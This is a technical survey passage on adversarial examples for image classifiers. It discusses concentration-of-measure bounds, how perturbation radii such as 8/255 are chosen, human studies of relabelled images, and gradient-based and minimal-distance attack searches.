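In L-infinity the bound is trivial, because the radius 6.3^(2/p) approaches 1 as p grows and a ball of radius 1 contains every image. A better proof could not lower the radius to 8/255, because some classifiers are robust in this metric. For the classifier that looks at one colour value, reaching 99% of either class takes a radius of 0.495. Concentration alone therefore can't explain why networks fail in L-infinity, the metric that most benchmarks use.

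### Spheres and generated images

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied classifiers that must tell which of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, an input lies on. They proved that, for any model with accuracy p on the inner sphere, the average L2 distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest misclassified point on it is at most of order Φ⁻¹(p)/√n.

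In 500 dimensions, if the error rate is 1%, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about 2.33/√500 ≈ 0.10. This average is largest when the errors form a cap, the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut. A cap that contains 1% of this sphere starts only 0.10 above the equator, and most of the sphere lies close to the equator.

A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million test points. A search restricted to the sphere still found points it misclassified, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart. Since these adversarial examples lie on the sphere, they are legitimate inputs with an unambiguous true label. This counts against the idea that adversarial examples must lie outside the data distribution, at least for this task.

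A simpler network, whose decision boundary is an ellipsoid, classifies every input correctly if all 500 of its coefficients lie in the right range. Training on unlimited data put them all in that range and left no adversarial examples. With a million training points, 325 fell outside it, and the network still had adversarial examples even though its estimated error rate was only about 10⁻²⁰.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, try to get closer to photographs. They assume that a generator g turns a list z of d independent normal random numbers into an image, and that g is smooth, so that moving z by some distance moves the image by at most L times as much. If no label covers more than half of the images, the share with a differently labelled image within distance η is at least

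1 − √(π/2) e^(−η²/(2L²))

At η = 2L, this is 83%. If the generator's images are scaled to have the same average length as z, which is close to √d, a perturbation of 2L is small whenever L is much less than √d. With L = 1, for example, it is 20% of an image's average length for d = 100 and 2% for d = 10,000.

This bound applies to changes of prediction, so unlike the bound for spheres, it also covers a classifier that never errs. Such a classifier must still change its label somewhere among the generated images, and under these assumptions most of those images lie near a point where the label changes.

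| Inputs | Distance | Adversarial if | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random bit strings | Flipped bits | The new input is mislabelled | A perfect classifier |
| All possible images of one size | L_p (empty for L-infinity) | The prediction changes | A class with more than half of all images |
| Points on a sphere | L2 | The new input is mislabelled | A perfect classifier |
| Images from a smooth generator | Any norm in which the generator is smooth | The prediction changes | A constant classifier |

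Fawzi and colleagues tested the bound with a generator trained on CIFAR-10, with d = 100. The bound implies that at least a quarter of the images have a differently labelled image within 10% of the average image length. The actual distance was 0.02% of that length for a standard network and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one, which are 500 and 50 times smaller. The bound is correct but explains little of these networks' vulnerability, since they could be far more robust without contradicting it.

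### Photographs are not static

Almost all possible images look like static, which is what choosing every colour value at random produces. When Dai and Gifford's theorem covers 99% of the images labelled "cat", nearly all of them are noise that the classifier happens to call a cat. Every actual photograph of a cat could be in the remaining 1%. Diochnos and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit to their bounds, which don't cover the distributions that produce images or voices.

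One can instead measure how concentrated real images are. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, define the concentration function

conc(α, ε) = the smallest probability of E_ε over all sets E with probability at least α

where E_ε contains every input within ε of E. If E is a classifier's error region, the probability of E_ε is its error-region risk at radius ε. A classifier with an error rate of at least α therefore has a risk of at least conc(α, ε). If this number is close to 1 for photographs, no imperfect classifier can be robust. If it is close to α, the geometry forces almost nothing.

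Nobody can check every set E, so Mahloujifar and colleagues searched among the regions that remain after removing boxes from the space. They chose E using one part of the data and measured its expansion on the rest. In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) searched instead among half-spaces, the regions on one side of a hyperplane. This search is simpler because the dual-norm formula gives the exact distance to a half-space.

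| Data | Error rate α | L-infinity radius | Risk of best region, 2019 | Risk of best region, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1% | 0.3 | 7.2% | 1.75% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 8/255 | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 16/255 | 28.8% | 7.3% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 5% | 0.01 | 10.2% | 5.6% |

These figures are upper estimates of the concentration function, because a better search could find a region that expands less. A test on artificial data suggests that the newer method comes close to the true value. For 784 independent normal variables, with α = 50% and a radius of 1, the theoretical value is 84.13%, and the newer method found 84.18%. Every region the older method found expanded to cover everything.

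On CIFAR-10, a classifier with a 5% error rate could in principle have a risk of only 6.3% at radius 8/255. At that radius, networks with standard training fail on almost every image, and the most robust network that Scionis and colleagues tested fails on a third. These gaps support Prescott and colleagues' conclusion that concentration is not the main cause of adversarial vulnerability on these datasets.

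Static varies equally in every direction, whereas photographs vary a lot in a few directions, such as overall brightness, and very little in most others. A half-space that contains the most extreme 1% of images along a direction of large variation can be far from most images. Gilmer and colleagues found such a half-space for MNIST, at an average L2 distance of 6.59 from the digits. For an ordinary network that misclassified 0.7% of digits, the average distance from a digit to the nearest mistake was only 1.3.

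These measurements show that a robust error region exists, but not that any training method could produce a classifier with that region. Building a classifier that is wrong only there would take full knowledge of the true labels. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that the concentration function ignores labels and so misstates the realistic limit. This objection is reasonable because a real network's mistakes are unlikely to be the images with the most extreme brightness. Zhao also doubts that concentration alone explains adversarial examples in practice.

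### Whether the bounds apply to people

Dai and Gifford argue that their theorem covers human vision too, because it applies to any procedure that assigns one label to every image. They imagine a person in a room with a monitor, who labels each image or leaves it unlabelled. The system stores each answer and repeats it if the same image comes up again, so it counts as a classifier. A person would presumably leave static unlabelled, and static makes up more than half of all images, so the labelled images together form an interesting class. For 99% of them, changing at most 634 colour values is therefore enough to turn an image that means something to the person into one that doesn't.

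The argument is valid, but it doesn't show that people have adversarial examples in the usual sense, because a change to 634 values can be easy to see. Dai and Gifford's illustration is a line drawing of a parachute, which is small in L0 but clearly visible when laid over a photograph or static. A line one pixel wide across the whole image changes only 224 pixels.

The 99% is also misleading here, because the theorem does not establish anything about clear photographs. For each clear photograph of a cat, there are vastly more images in which a cat is only just recognisable through noise. Most of the images that a person would label are therefore probably borderline cases, and it is not surprising that a small change can alter how they are classified.

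Dai and Gifford draw the more useful conclusion from it that if people change their answer after certain small perturbations, a system that sees as people do should do the same. Robustness to every perturbation of a given size is then the wrong goal. This is also a reason to compare a prediction with the true label of the changed image.

Fawzi and colleagues argue that if people are robust to small perturbations, photographs can't come from a generator that is both smooth and very high-dimensional. If they did, the theorem would imply that nearby adversarial examples exist for people too.

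### Networks with random weights

Another group of theorems makes no assumption about how images are distributed. They apply to a fixed input, which may be a photograph, and a network with random weights, as it has before training. Daniely and Mehalel summarise the progress. A 2020 proof showed that fully connected networks of constant depth whose layers get narrower have adversarial examples at an L2 distance of about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors. By 2023, other proofs had removed the condition on width. A 2025 proof extended the result to convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, but with a larger distance and no efficient way to find the examples.

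Daniely and Mehalel prove that a distance of order ‖x‖/√d is also enough for convolutional networks, provided that most input values aren't close to zero. A single gradient step of that size changes the prediction with a probability of at least 95%. The quantity ‖x‖/√d is the root-mean-square of the input values, so for an image whose values are around 0.5, the perturbation is of the same order as changing one colour value by 0.5, however many values the image has.

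The idea of the proof is easiest to see with a path that follows the gradient continuously. The classifier has two labels, so its prediction changes when its score changes sign. With high probability, three things hold:

- The score at x is at most some constant a in size.
- The gradient at x has a length of at least some constant C.
- Within distance 2a/C of x, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

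The gradient's length therefore stays above 2C/3 along the whole path. Following the gradient for a distance of 2a/C moves the score by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, which is more than a, so the score changes sign.

The theorem requires constant depth, layers that don't widen too much and a smooth activation function. The smoothness condition excludes ReLU, the most common activation, which sets negative signals to zero and has a kink at zero. Daniely and Mehalel expect that a similar proof would work for ReLU. The hidden constants also depend on the architecture, so the result doesn't give a radius for any particular network.

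A random network hasn't learned anything, so a change in its prediction isn't meaningfully an error. In Carlini and Wagner's experiments, an average L2 change of only 0.32 was enough to change the prediction of an undefended ImageNet network. This is roughly the scale in the theorem, which suggests that the theorem may be relevant to trained networks too. But training can move a network far from its random initial state. One adversarially trained ImageNet network still labels a quarter of its test images correctly under attack at an L2 radius of 3. These theorems make the fragility of ordinary networks less surprising, but they don't show that it is unavoidable.

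### How much of the input space each label covers

Salvatore and colleagues look for the cause in trained networks. For each class, they consider the set of images that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. They sample this set by starting from random static and following the gradient until the confidence passes 90%.

They then estimate how many dimensions the samples spread over, mainly with the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances of the samples along their principal directions, it is

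(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

This ratio equals 1 if all the variation is along one direction and D if it is spread equally over D directions. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For real photographs of one class, it was about 10. On ImageNet, a standard network's sets had more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions.

CLIP, a model that matches images with text, gave similar results. The sets of images it matched to a text had more than 135,000 dimensions, and the set for a string of random letters had as many as the set for "a photo of a bedroom". Salvatore and colleagues call the mismatch with human perception "exponential misalignment", because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. They argue that if the set of images a network calls "cat" fills almost the whole space, every photograph of a dog must be close to it.

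In a simple model, the set is a d-dimensional ellipsoid in a D-dimensional space. Each of the D − d missing dimensions adds 1/6 to the expected squared distance from a random image, because 1/6 is the average squared difference between two random values between 0 and 1. When D is 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one.

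They tested the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional sets, although none had been trained to have them. The most robust networks still had participation ratios of around 250, but the sets for a few classes had lower ratios, and their samples began to look like real objects. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, for example, the sets for horse, dog and deer had ratios of 140, 133 and 80, and some of their samples were recognisable. Samples from almost all the other sets looked like static.

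The link with robust accuracy is informative. Salvatore and colleagues present the correlation between distance and participation ratio as a second confirmation, but it is weaker evidence because it follows partly from the method. Each search starts from random noise and stops as soon as the network is confident. If a fragile network becomes confident after a tiny change, the sample is still almost the same noise, which varies in every direction. A short distance therefore produces a high participation ratio.

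It is also unclear whether low dimension makes a network robust or adversarial training produces both. Adversarial training could lower the dimension because static is harder to alter until a robust network confidently classifies it as a cat. Lowering the dimension directly and then measuring robust accuracy on photographs would help to settle this.

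## Choosing the radius

A smaller radius strengthens a claim that a network is vulnerable and weakens a claim that it is robust. But keeping the same label throughout the ball is desirable only if every image in it belongs to the same class, because otherwise a classifier that never changes its prediction is wrong on some of them.

### Half the distance between classes

Suppose two inputs x₁ and x₂ have different true labels and lie at most 2r apart. In L1, L2 and L-infinity, their midpoint lies in the balls of radius r around both inputs. A classifier gives the midpoint only one label, so it cannot classify both inputs correctly and also be constant on each ball. In L0, the same argument works with an image that takes half of the differing values from x₁ and half from x₂.

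The radius must therefore be less than half the distance between the closest two inputs with different true labels. A larger radius limits robust accuracy, though perhaps only slightly. The classifier can be robustly correct on at most one image in each pair that is too close together for the radius, so 100 separate pairs in a test set of 10,000 would limit robust accuracy to 99%. As with the grey image, the error-region definition has no such limit.

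Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, prove the converse with a classifier like the nearest-image one described earlier. If inputs of different classes are always more than 2r apart, choosing the class that contains the nearest input is correct and constant on every ball of radius r. At an input of class y, the distance to class y is 0 and the distance to every other class is more than 2r. Moving by at most r changes each of these distances by at most r, so class y is still the nearest. (Yang and colleagues also allow a distance of exactly 2r, where two classes can tie at the midpoint.)

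They then measured L-infinity distances between differently labelled images in four datasets. The last column shows half the distance between the closest such pair in the training set, which is the upper limit on the radius.

| Data | Usual radius | Closest training pair | Closest test and training pair | Upper limit on radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 or 0.3 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 (27/255) |
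| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 (12/255) |
| Nine-class subset of ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 (23/255) |

All the usual radii are below the limit, so overlapping classes can't explain why networks have low robust accuracy on these images. To check that a network can represent a classifier that is both accurate and robust at these radii, Yang and colleagues trained standard architectures on both the training and test images. This would invalidate a benchmark result, but it is acceptable for showing that such a classifier exists. Robust accuracy reached 99.98% on MNIST at a radius of 0.1, and 99.90% on SVHN and 99.99% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.031.

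Such a classifier may be hard to learn from other images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) analyses the rule that copies the label of the nearest training image. For L2 robustness, that rule might need on the order of c^d·d^(d/2) examples, where c is a constant and d is the number of coordinates. This is more than any dataset of photographs could contain.

The smallest distance also depends heavily on a few images. The SVHN figure leaves out three of the 73,257 training images, including one that appears twice, labelled 1 in one place and 5 in the other. With that image included, the distance would be zero and no positive radius would be small enough. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) found nearly identical examples with different labels in five of 13 datasets. In the worst of these, 32% of the examples had to be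 removed to separate the classes. For data like these, counting the inputs that have a differently labelled neighbour within 2r is more useful than reporting the minimum.

Measurements of the distance between classes must also use the same metric and units as the perturbation radius. *OCCAM* (2024) reports that Tiny ImageNet images of different classes are typically well separated in L1, L2 and L-infinity. However, these distances are between features that trained networks extract from the images, so they don't set a limit on a radius in pixel values.

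### Where 0.3 and 8/255 came from

The usual radii don't seem to have come from measurements of this kind. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, found that standard values had emerged for each dataset: 0.1 and 0.3 on MNIST, and 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They knew of no reasons given for these choices.

In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues used a radius of 0.25 on MNIST. Madry and colleagues later trained a widely used MNIST network at 0.3, and Yang and colleagues cite that work for their CIFAR-10 radius of 0.031.

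Salvatore and colleagues call 8/255 the most common case for CIFAR, and in November 2026 *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* still used 8/255 for CIFAR and 4/255 for ImageNet. A shared radius makes results comparable, which is a good reason to report it, but it isn't evidence that images keep their labels up to 8/255 or lose them soon after.

*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) also observes that researchers have chosen radii arbitrarily for each dataset, and proposes choosing the one at which attacks reach a target success rate,

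η(ε) = 1 − (robust accuracy at ε) / (ordinary accuracy)

If ordinary accuracy is 90%, for example, a target attack success rate of 50% selects the radius at which robust accuracy is 45%. This is a sensible way to keep a test from being too easy or too hard. But the result isn't evidence that the model is vulnerable, because the attack would have the same success rate on any model that fails at some radius, if the radius were chosen this way.

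### When the true label changes and the prediction doesn't

An invariance-based adversarial example is an x′ in the ball that has a different true label from x (c(x′) ≠ c(x)) but gets the same prediction (h(x′) = h(x)). Such a point is adversarial only under the error-region definition.

Jacobsen and colleagues built a simple case from the two concentric spheres described earlier, with radii 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. Their classifier ignores ten coordinates and computes the length of the vector formed by the other 490. It labels a point "outer" if this length exceeds a threshold halfway between the largest length among the inner training points and the smallest among the outer ones. Ten coordinates contribute little to the length of a random point, so the classifier is right on nearly 100% of test points.

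It fails in two ways:

- Starting from a point on the outer sphere, an attacker shrinks the 490 coordinates until their length is below b and enlarges the other ten to keep the total at 1.3. The point is still on the outer sphere, but the prediction changes to "inner".
- Starting from a point on the inner sphere, an attacker leaves the 490 coordinates alone and enlarges the other ten until the total length is 1.3. The point is now on the outer sphere, but the prediction is still "inner".

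For a typical inner point, the ten ignored coordinates have a length of √0.02 ≈ 0.14 and have to reach √(1.69 − 0.98) ≈ 0.84, so the second attack needs an L2 change of about 0.70. A radius below 0.3, the gap between the spheres, rules out this attack for every inner point. At larger radii, a test that looks only for changed predictions misses it. Moving an inner point around its own sphere never changes the prediction either, so a test set with mostly inner points would make this classifier look far more robust than it is.

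### Digits that people relabel

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for such examples on MNIST. For each of 100 random test digits, their program rotated, shifted, sheared and resized training images of other numerals to find the closest match, then blended the digit towards that match as far as the L-infinity radius allowed. An L0 version copied over only the groups of pixels that seemed to matter, about 26 pixels on average. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

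Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a label other than the original one. This never happened with unaltered digits. The table shows how often the program succeeded and how often three models gave the same new label as the people on the successful images. Binary-ABS is a model designed to be robust on MNIST.

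| Change allowed | People's label changed | Undefended network | Network trained at L-infinity 0.3 | Binary-ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, about 26 pixels | 55% | 80% | 56% | 47% |
| L-infinity 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| L-infinity 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 16% | 8% |

When the digits were altered by hand, the success rate was 26% at radius 0.3 and 88% at 0.4. The model percentages at 0.3 come from only about 21 images, but the undefended network did best in every row. Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks at radii from 0 to 0.4, and those trained at larger radii agreed less with people on the altered digits. Even networks trained at radii below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one, so choosing a small radius reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

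They also tested a network with a certificate at radius 0.4. For 87% of the MNIST test digits, a proof guarantees that the network gives the original label throughout the ball. On the 100 automatically altered digits, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, as expected from the proof, but it matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade digits, it matched them 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but many of these balls contain images that people label differently from the original, and a network that gives the same label throughout the ball gets those images wrong.

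The separation limit of a dataset can show that a radius is too large, but not that it is small enough. The limit for MNIST is 0.37, which rules out a radius of 0.4 but not 0.3, yet people relabelled about a quarter of the digits altered by hand at 0.3. The limit misses these cases because it depends only on the images in the dataset. MNIST digits are centred, upright and almost purely black and white, so the dataset contains hardly any faint or ambiguous strokes. Rounding every pixel to black or white before classification would therefore reduce accuracy only slightly and would resist most changes below 0.5. But Jacobsen and colleagues show that it would also erase the difference between some images that people read as a 1 and others that they read as a 4.

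### Photographs at 8/255

For CIFAR-10, the separation limit is 27/255. Tramèr and colleagues cite a study by Sharif and colleagues in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people, and another study in which changes of 32/255 could gradually turn one class into another. They note that some defences nevertheless aim for robustness at 32/255.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted curves that predict robust accuracy at a radius of 8/255 from training compute. Even at this radius, the curves level off near 90%. Their best network reached 73.71%, and a standard set of attacks succeeded on the other 2,629 of the 10,000 test images.

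Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled those 2,629 altered images and rated their confidence as high or low. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the whole test set. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong label, because the attack had produced a recognisable object of another class. Most of the other invalid images showed no clear object.

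If people labeled the remaining 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the level at which the curves flatten. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

The match at 90% is less striking than it looks, because some of the human error is due to the dataset and not to the attack. The estimate implies that people labelled about 64% of the 2,629 altered images correctly, which Bartoldson and colleagues put at 25% below their accuracy on the unaltered versions. People therefore mislabelled more than a tenth of the unaltered photographs, which are tiny and hard to label. The labellers were also three colleagues who knew the purpose of the experiment, so they represent the public poorly. Still, a robust accuracy of 100% at 8/255 is probably the wrong target for CIFAR-10.

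These invalid images came from attacks on an unusually robust network. Bartoldson and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in which people's responses depended heavily on which network was attacked. Elsayed and colleagues (2018) found that images made to fool ordinary networks misled people only when they had little time to look. Gaziv and colleagues (2023) found that small L2 perturbations of ImageNet photographs could change what people saw, and more easily when the attacked network had been made robust. In that study, extra time did not always help people find the right class.

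A radius of 8/255 is more reliable for showing that an ordinary network is vulnerable than for measuring how far a very robust one falls short. An ordinary network fails on perturbations that people hardly notice. To change a robust network's prediction, an attack often has to change what the picture shows, so the prediction counted as a mistake may be the answer a person would give.

### Failures just outside the ball

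If the radius is too small, a model can pass the test and fail just beyond it. Tramèr and colleagues trained MNIST networks against L-infinity perturbations of four sizes and attacked each of them at 0.3 and 0.4:

| Training radius | Robust accuracy at 0.3 | Robust accuracy at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 6% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 92% | 7% |
| 0.4 | 93% | 90% |

The last two networks appear equally robust at 0.3, but one of them has almost no robustness at 0.4. Some digits altered by 0.4 may no longer show the original numeral, so not every changed prediction at that radius is an error. But the network trained at 0.2 also loses almost all its robustness by 0.3, where people would read fewer of the altered digits as a different numeral.

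Risse and colleagues saw signs of this at a much smaller radius. For networks trained at 0.1 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, the error rate begins to rise differently at almost exactly 0.1. They suggest that training may push the decision boundary only just beyond the chosen radius, which would lower the reported error without making the network more like human vision.

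A small radius can also reverse a comparison between networks. Risse and colleagues attacked small CIFAR-10 networks at three radii. At 1/255, the network with adversarial training had the lowest error of the four robust networks, 38%, while one trained with a method called robust loss had 43%. At 4/255, adversarial training had a higher error than robust loss, 68% to 57%. At 8/255, it had the highest error of the four, 92% to robust loss's 73%. All three radii are in common use, so a researcher could honestly report any of these rankings.

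### Asking people what they can see

One can also choose the radius by showing altered images to people. Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, did this for networks that detect whether a voter has filled in a ballot bubble. An attacker who controls a printer could add faint noise to blank bubbles so that the network classifies them as votes. The noise must not make voters suspicious, so visibility is the right limit in this case.

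Ballot images had no standard radius, so Kamal and colleagues printed altered bubbles at six noise levels for each kind of attack, and six US election security experts decided by majority vote which levels were imperceptible. The resulting limits were 16/255 in L-infinity, 2 in L2, 20 in L1 and one pixel in L0.

These limits don't convert into one another. A bubble image has 40 × 50 = 2,000 pixels, so changing every pixel by 16/255 gives an L2 distance of 2.8 and an L1 distance of 125, both above the limits for those metrics. People evidently tolerate noise spread over the whole image better than the same L1 distance concentrated in a few dark specks. A panel can account for this difference, which a formula for converting between norms would miss.

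However, the limits are only as precise as the levels offered. The L1 levels went from 20 to 200 and the L0 levels from one pixel to ten, so each true threshold could lie anywhere in between. This gap especially matters for L0, because at the panel's limit of one changed pixel, one of the networks had a robust accuracy of 99.8%, and Kamal and colleagues suggest that larger budgets are needed to reduce robustness reliably.

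A visibility panel also tests only whether people notice a change, while a labelling study tests whether the change alters the label they give. People may notice a smudge long before it makes a blank bubble look filled. A radius based on visibility suits an attacker who has to stay hidden, but it is too small for one who doesn't, such as the spammers who could add a thousand words to an advertisement.

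### A limit for each input

A few strokes can turn some digits into others, while other digits need much larger changes. Jacobsen and colleagues found some pairs of classes easier to attack than others and concluded that one radius for a whole dataset may be hard to justify. Tramèr and colleagues define a limit for each input instead:

ε*(x) = min{‖δ‖ : x + δ has a true label other than c(x)}

Images that show nothing recognisable don't count as having another label. If r is smaller than ε*(x), the ball around x contains no invariance-based adversarial examples.

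Nobody can compute ε*(x) for a photograph, because that would require the true label of every nearby image. Half the distance to the nearest differently labelled image in the dataset is easy to compute, but the MNIST study shows that such distances can be very misleading.

A single L2 radius may not suit every perturbation of an image. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple at an L2 distance of 19, and random noise of the same length was invisible. A classifier whose prediction stays constant out to a radius of 19 around this photograph gets the pineapple wrong, while one whose prediction is constant only to a smaller radius may fail on invisible noise. The usual L2 radius for ImageNet is 3, which excludes the pineapple but also a great deal of harmless noise.

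They prove that finding a distance without this defect is as hard as the classification task itself. Suppose every input were closer to all inputs that share its true label than to any input that doesn't. A classifier could then label every input correctly by storing one example of each class and copying the label of the nearest one. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives such a distance, which is 0 if two inputs have the same label and 1 if they don't.

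### Reporting the whole curve

Researchers can plot the risk at every radius instead of choosing one, as *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed. Risse and colleagues do this for the corrupted-instance risk. Measuring the curve requires estimating each input's minimal distance, which the next section explains.

The curves of error against radius for two classifiers can cross, so the choice of radius can determine which classifier looks better. Risse and colleagues give an example in which one classifier has an error of 50% at both ε and 2ε, while the other has 0% at ε and 100% at 2ε. Of the 22 robustness papers they counted from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020, twelve reported a single radius, five reported a few, and only five covered a wide range.

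The rankings of recent networks also change with the radius. When Scionis and colleagues varied the L2 radius, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places. When they varied the L-infinity radius, all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two. They observed only one pair of networks whose L-infinity curves crossed beyond the usual radius, so most of the reordering in that metric probably happens at smaller radii.

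One way to rank networks without choosing a radius is to plot each network's robust accuracy against the radius, then divide the area under its curve by the area for an imaginary network. On each image, the imaginary network is as robust as the most robust network tested on that image. The score therefore depends on which networks are in the comparison. It also gives equal weight to every radius up to the one at which the imaginary network fails on every image. At the larger radii, people may no longer see the original object, so the score can reward a network for keeping a prediction that should change.

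The curve is more informative than the score if it shows which radii matter, which it can do by marking the separation limit and the radius at which people begin to change their labels. For CIFAR-10 in L-infinity, the separation limit is 27/255, and Bartoldson and colleagues' results suggest that the second radius is at most 8/255 for very robust networks.

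## Checking whether a ball contains an adversarial example

Once someone has chosen the comparison, the metric and the radius, each ball either contains an adversarial example or doesn't, but nobody can check every image in it. In an L-infinity ball of radius 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in an 8-bit CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, so the ball holds up to 17^3072 images, a number with 3,780 digits. Researchers therefore either search the ball for an adversarial example or try to prove that it contains none.

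A network with two input pixels is small enough to check by hand. Suppose it computes

u = max(0, x₁ − x₂), v = max(0, x₂ − x₁), score = 0.3 − u − v

The score equals 0.3 − |x₁ − x₂|. The network predicts "plain" when the score is zero or more and "edge" when it is negative. The grey image (0.5, 0.5) has a score of 0.3. Within L-infinity distance r of it, the two pixels can differ by at most 2r, so the lowest score in the ball is 0.3 − 2r. The ball therefore contains an adversarial example exactly when r is above 0.15.

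### Searching for the largest loss

One kind of search fixes the radius r and looks for the perturbation with the largest loss. The usual method is projected gradient ascent, which most papers call PGD, for "projected gradient descent":

1. Start at the original image x or at a random point in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values.
3. Take a small step that raises the loss. In L-infinity, every value moves by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. In L2, the image moves a fixed distance along the gradient.
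4. If the step has left the ball, move to the nearest point of the ball (the projection). Then clip every pixel value to between 0 and 1.
5. Stop if the classifier's label is now different. Otherwise return to step 2, until the allowed number of steps runs out.

The loss in step 2 uses the true label for the corrupted-instance definition and the classifier's own label for the prediction-change definition. Clipping in step 4 can't move the image out of the ball, because it only brings a pixel value closer to its original value.

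The projection depends on the norm. The last column shows the projection of the change (0.3, −0.1) onto a ball of radius 0.2, or of radius 1 for L0.

| Norm | Projection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | Cut every change to between −r and r | (0.2, −0.1) |
| L2 | If the change is longer than r, shrink all of it by the factor r/‖δ‖₂ | (0.19, −0.06) |
| L1 | If the changes add up to more than r, move them all towards 0 by the same amount, stopping at 0, until they add up to r | (0.2, 0) |
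| L0 | Keep the r largest changes and undo the rest | (0.3, 0) |

Goodfellow and colleagues' attack takes a single step of size r. Kurakin and colleagues later replaced it with several smaller steps, and Carlini and Wagner report that this gave better results. By default, *Auto-ART* takes 100 steps of about 2/255 at a radius of 8/255. A pixel can reach the edge of the ball in four or five steps, and the remaining steps let it change direction as the gradient changes.

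On the two-pixel network, this search fails if it starts at (0.5, 0.5). Both u and v are at the kink of the max function there, and standard software sets the slope at the kink to zero, so the gradient is zero and the search never moves. A search that starts from a random point where x₁ is slightly larger than x₂ raises x₁ and lowers x₂ until it reaches (0.5 + r, 0.5 − r), which has the lowest score in the ball. It is therefore worth running the search from several random starts.

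A high loss also doesn't guarantee a wrong label. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares two perturbed copies of an image whose true label is 4, out of ten labels. The network labels the first copy correctly, giving label 4 a probability of 30.25% and every other label at most 20.24%, with a loss of 1.196. It mislabels the second copy as 6, giving label 4 a probability of 34.74% and label 6 a probability of 57.45%, yet the loss is lower, at 1.057. A search for the largest loss would therefore select the copy that the network labels correctly.

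The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability of the true label. If the loss is below ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the true label has more than half of the probability, so the prediction is correct. With ten labels, if the loss is above ln 10 ≈ 2.30, the true label has less than a tenth of the probability, so another label has more and the prediction is wrong. Between these values, the loss alone doesn't determine whether the prediction is correct. Liu and colleagues maximise the gap between the most probable wrong label and the true one instead of the loss, and report a stronger attack than earlier gradient methods.

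### Searching for the smallest change

The alternative is to set no radius and look for the shortest perturbation that changes the label, as Szegedy and colleagues did in 2013. With the penalty method that Carlini and Wagner describe, the steps are:

1. Choose a wrong label l and a weight λ.
2. Look for the δ that minimises λ‖δ‖₂² + loss(x + δ, l), with every pixel value between 0 and 1.
3. If x + δ gets the label l, record its distance and raise λ, which makes distance count for more. If it doesn't, lower λ.
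4. Repeat, each time trying a λ between the largest that worked and the smallest that failed.
5. Keep the shortest perturbation found. If any wrong label will do, run the search for each of them and keep the shortest overall.

Suppose only one pixel can change, the label flips when the change δ reaches 0.1, and the loss is (0.2 − δ)². Then λδ² + (0.2 − δ)² is smallest at δ = 0.2/(1 + λ). With λ = 0.25, δ is 0.16, which flips the label but is larger than necessary. With λ = 3, δ is 0.05, which is too small to flip it. Repeatedly halving the interval between these two values of λ converges to λ = 1, where δ = 0.1.

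This search gives one distance per image, and those distances give the whole curve of robust accuracy against radius. Robust accuracy at radius r is the share of images with a distance greater than r, counting images the classifier already gets wrong as distance zero. Repeating a fixed-radius search at larger and smaller radii for each image can produce the same curve.

### When a search finds nothing

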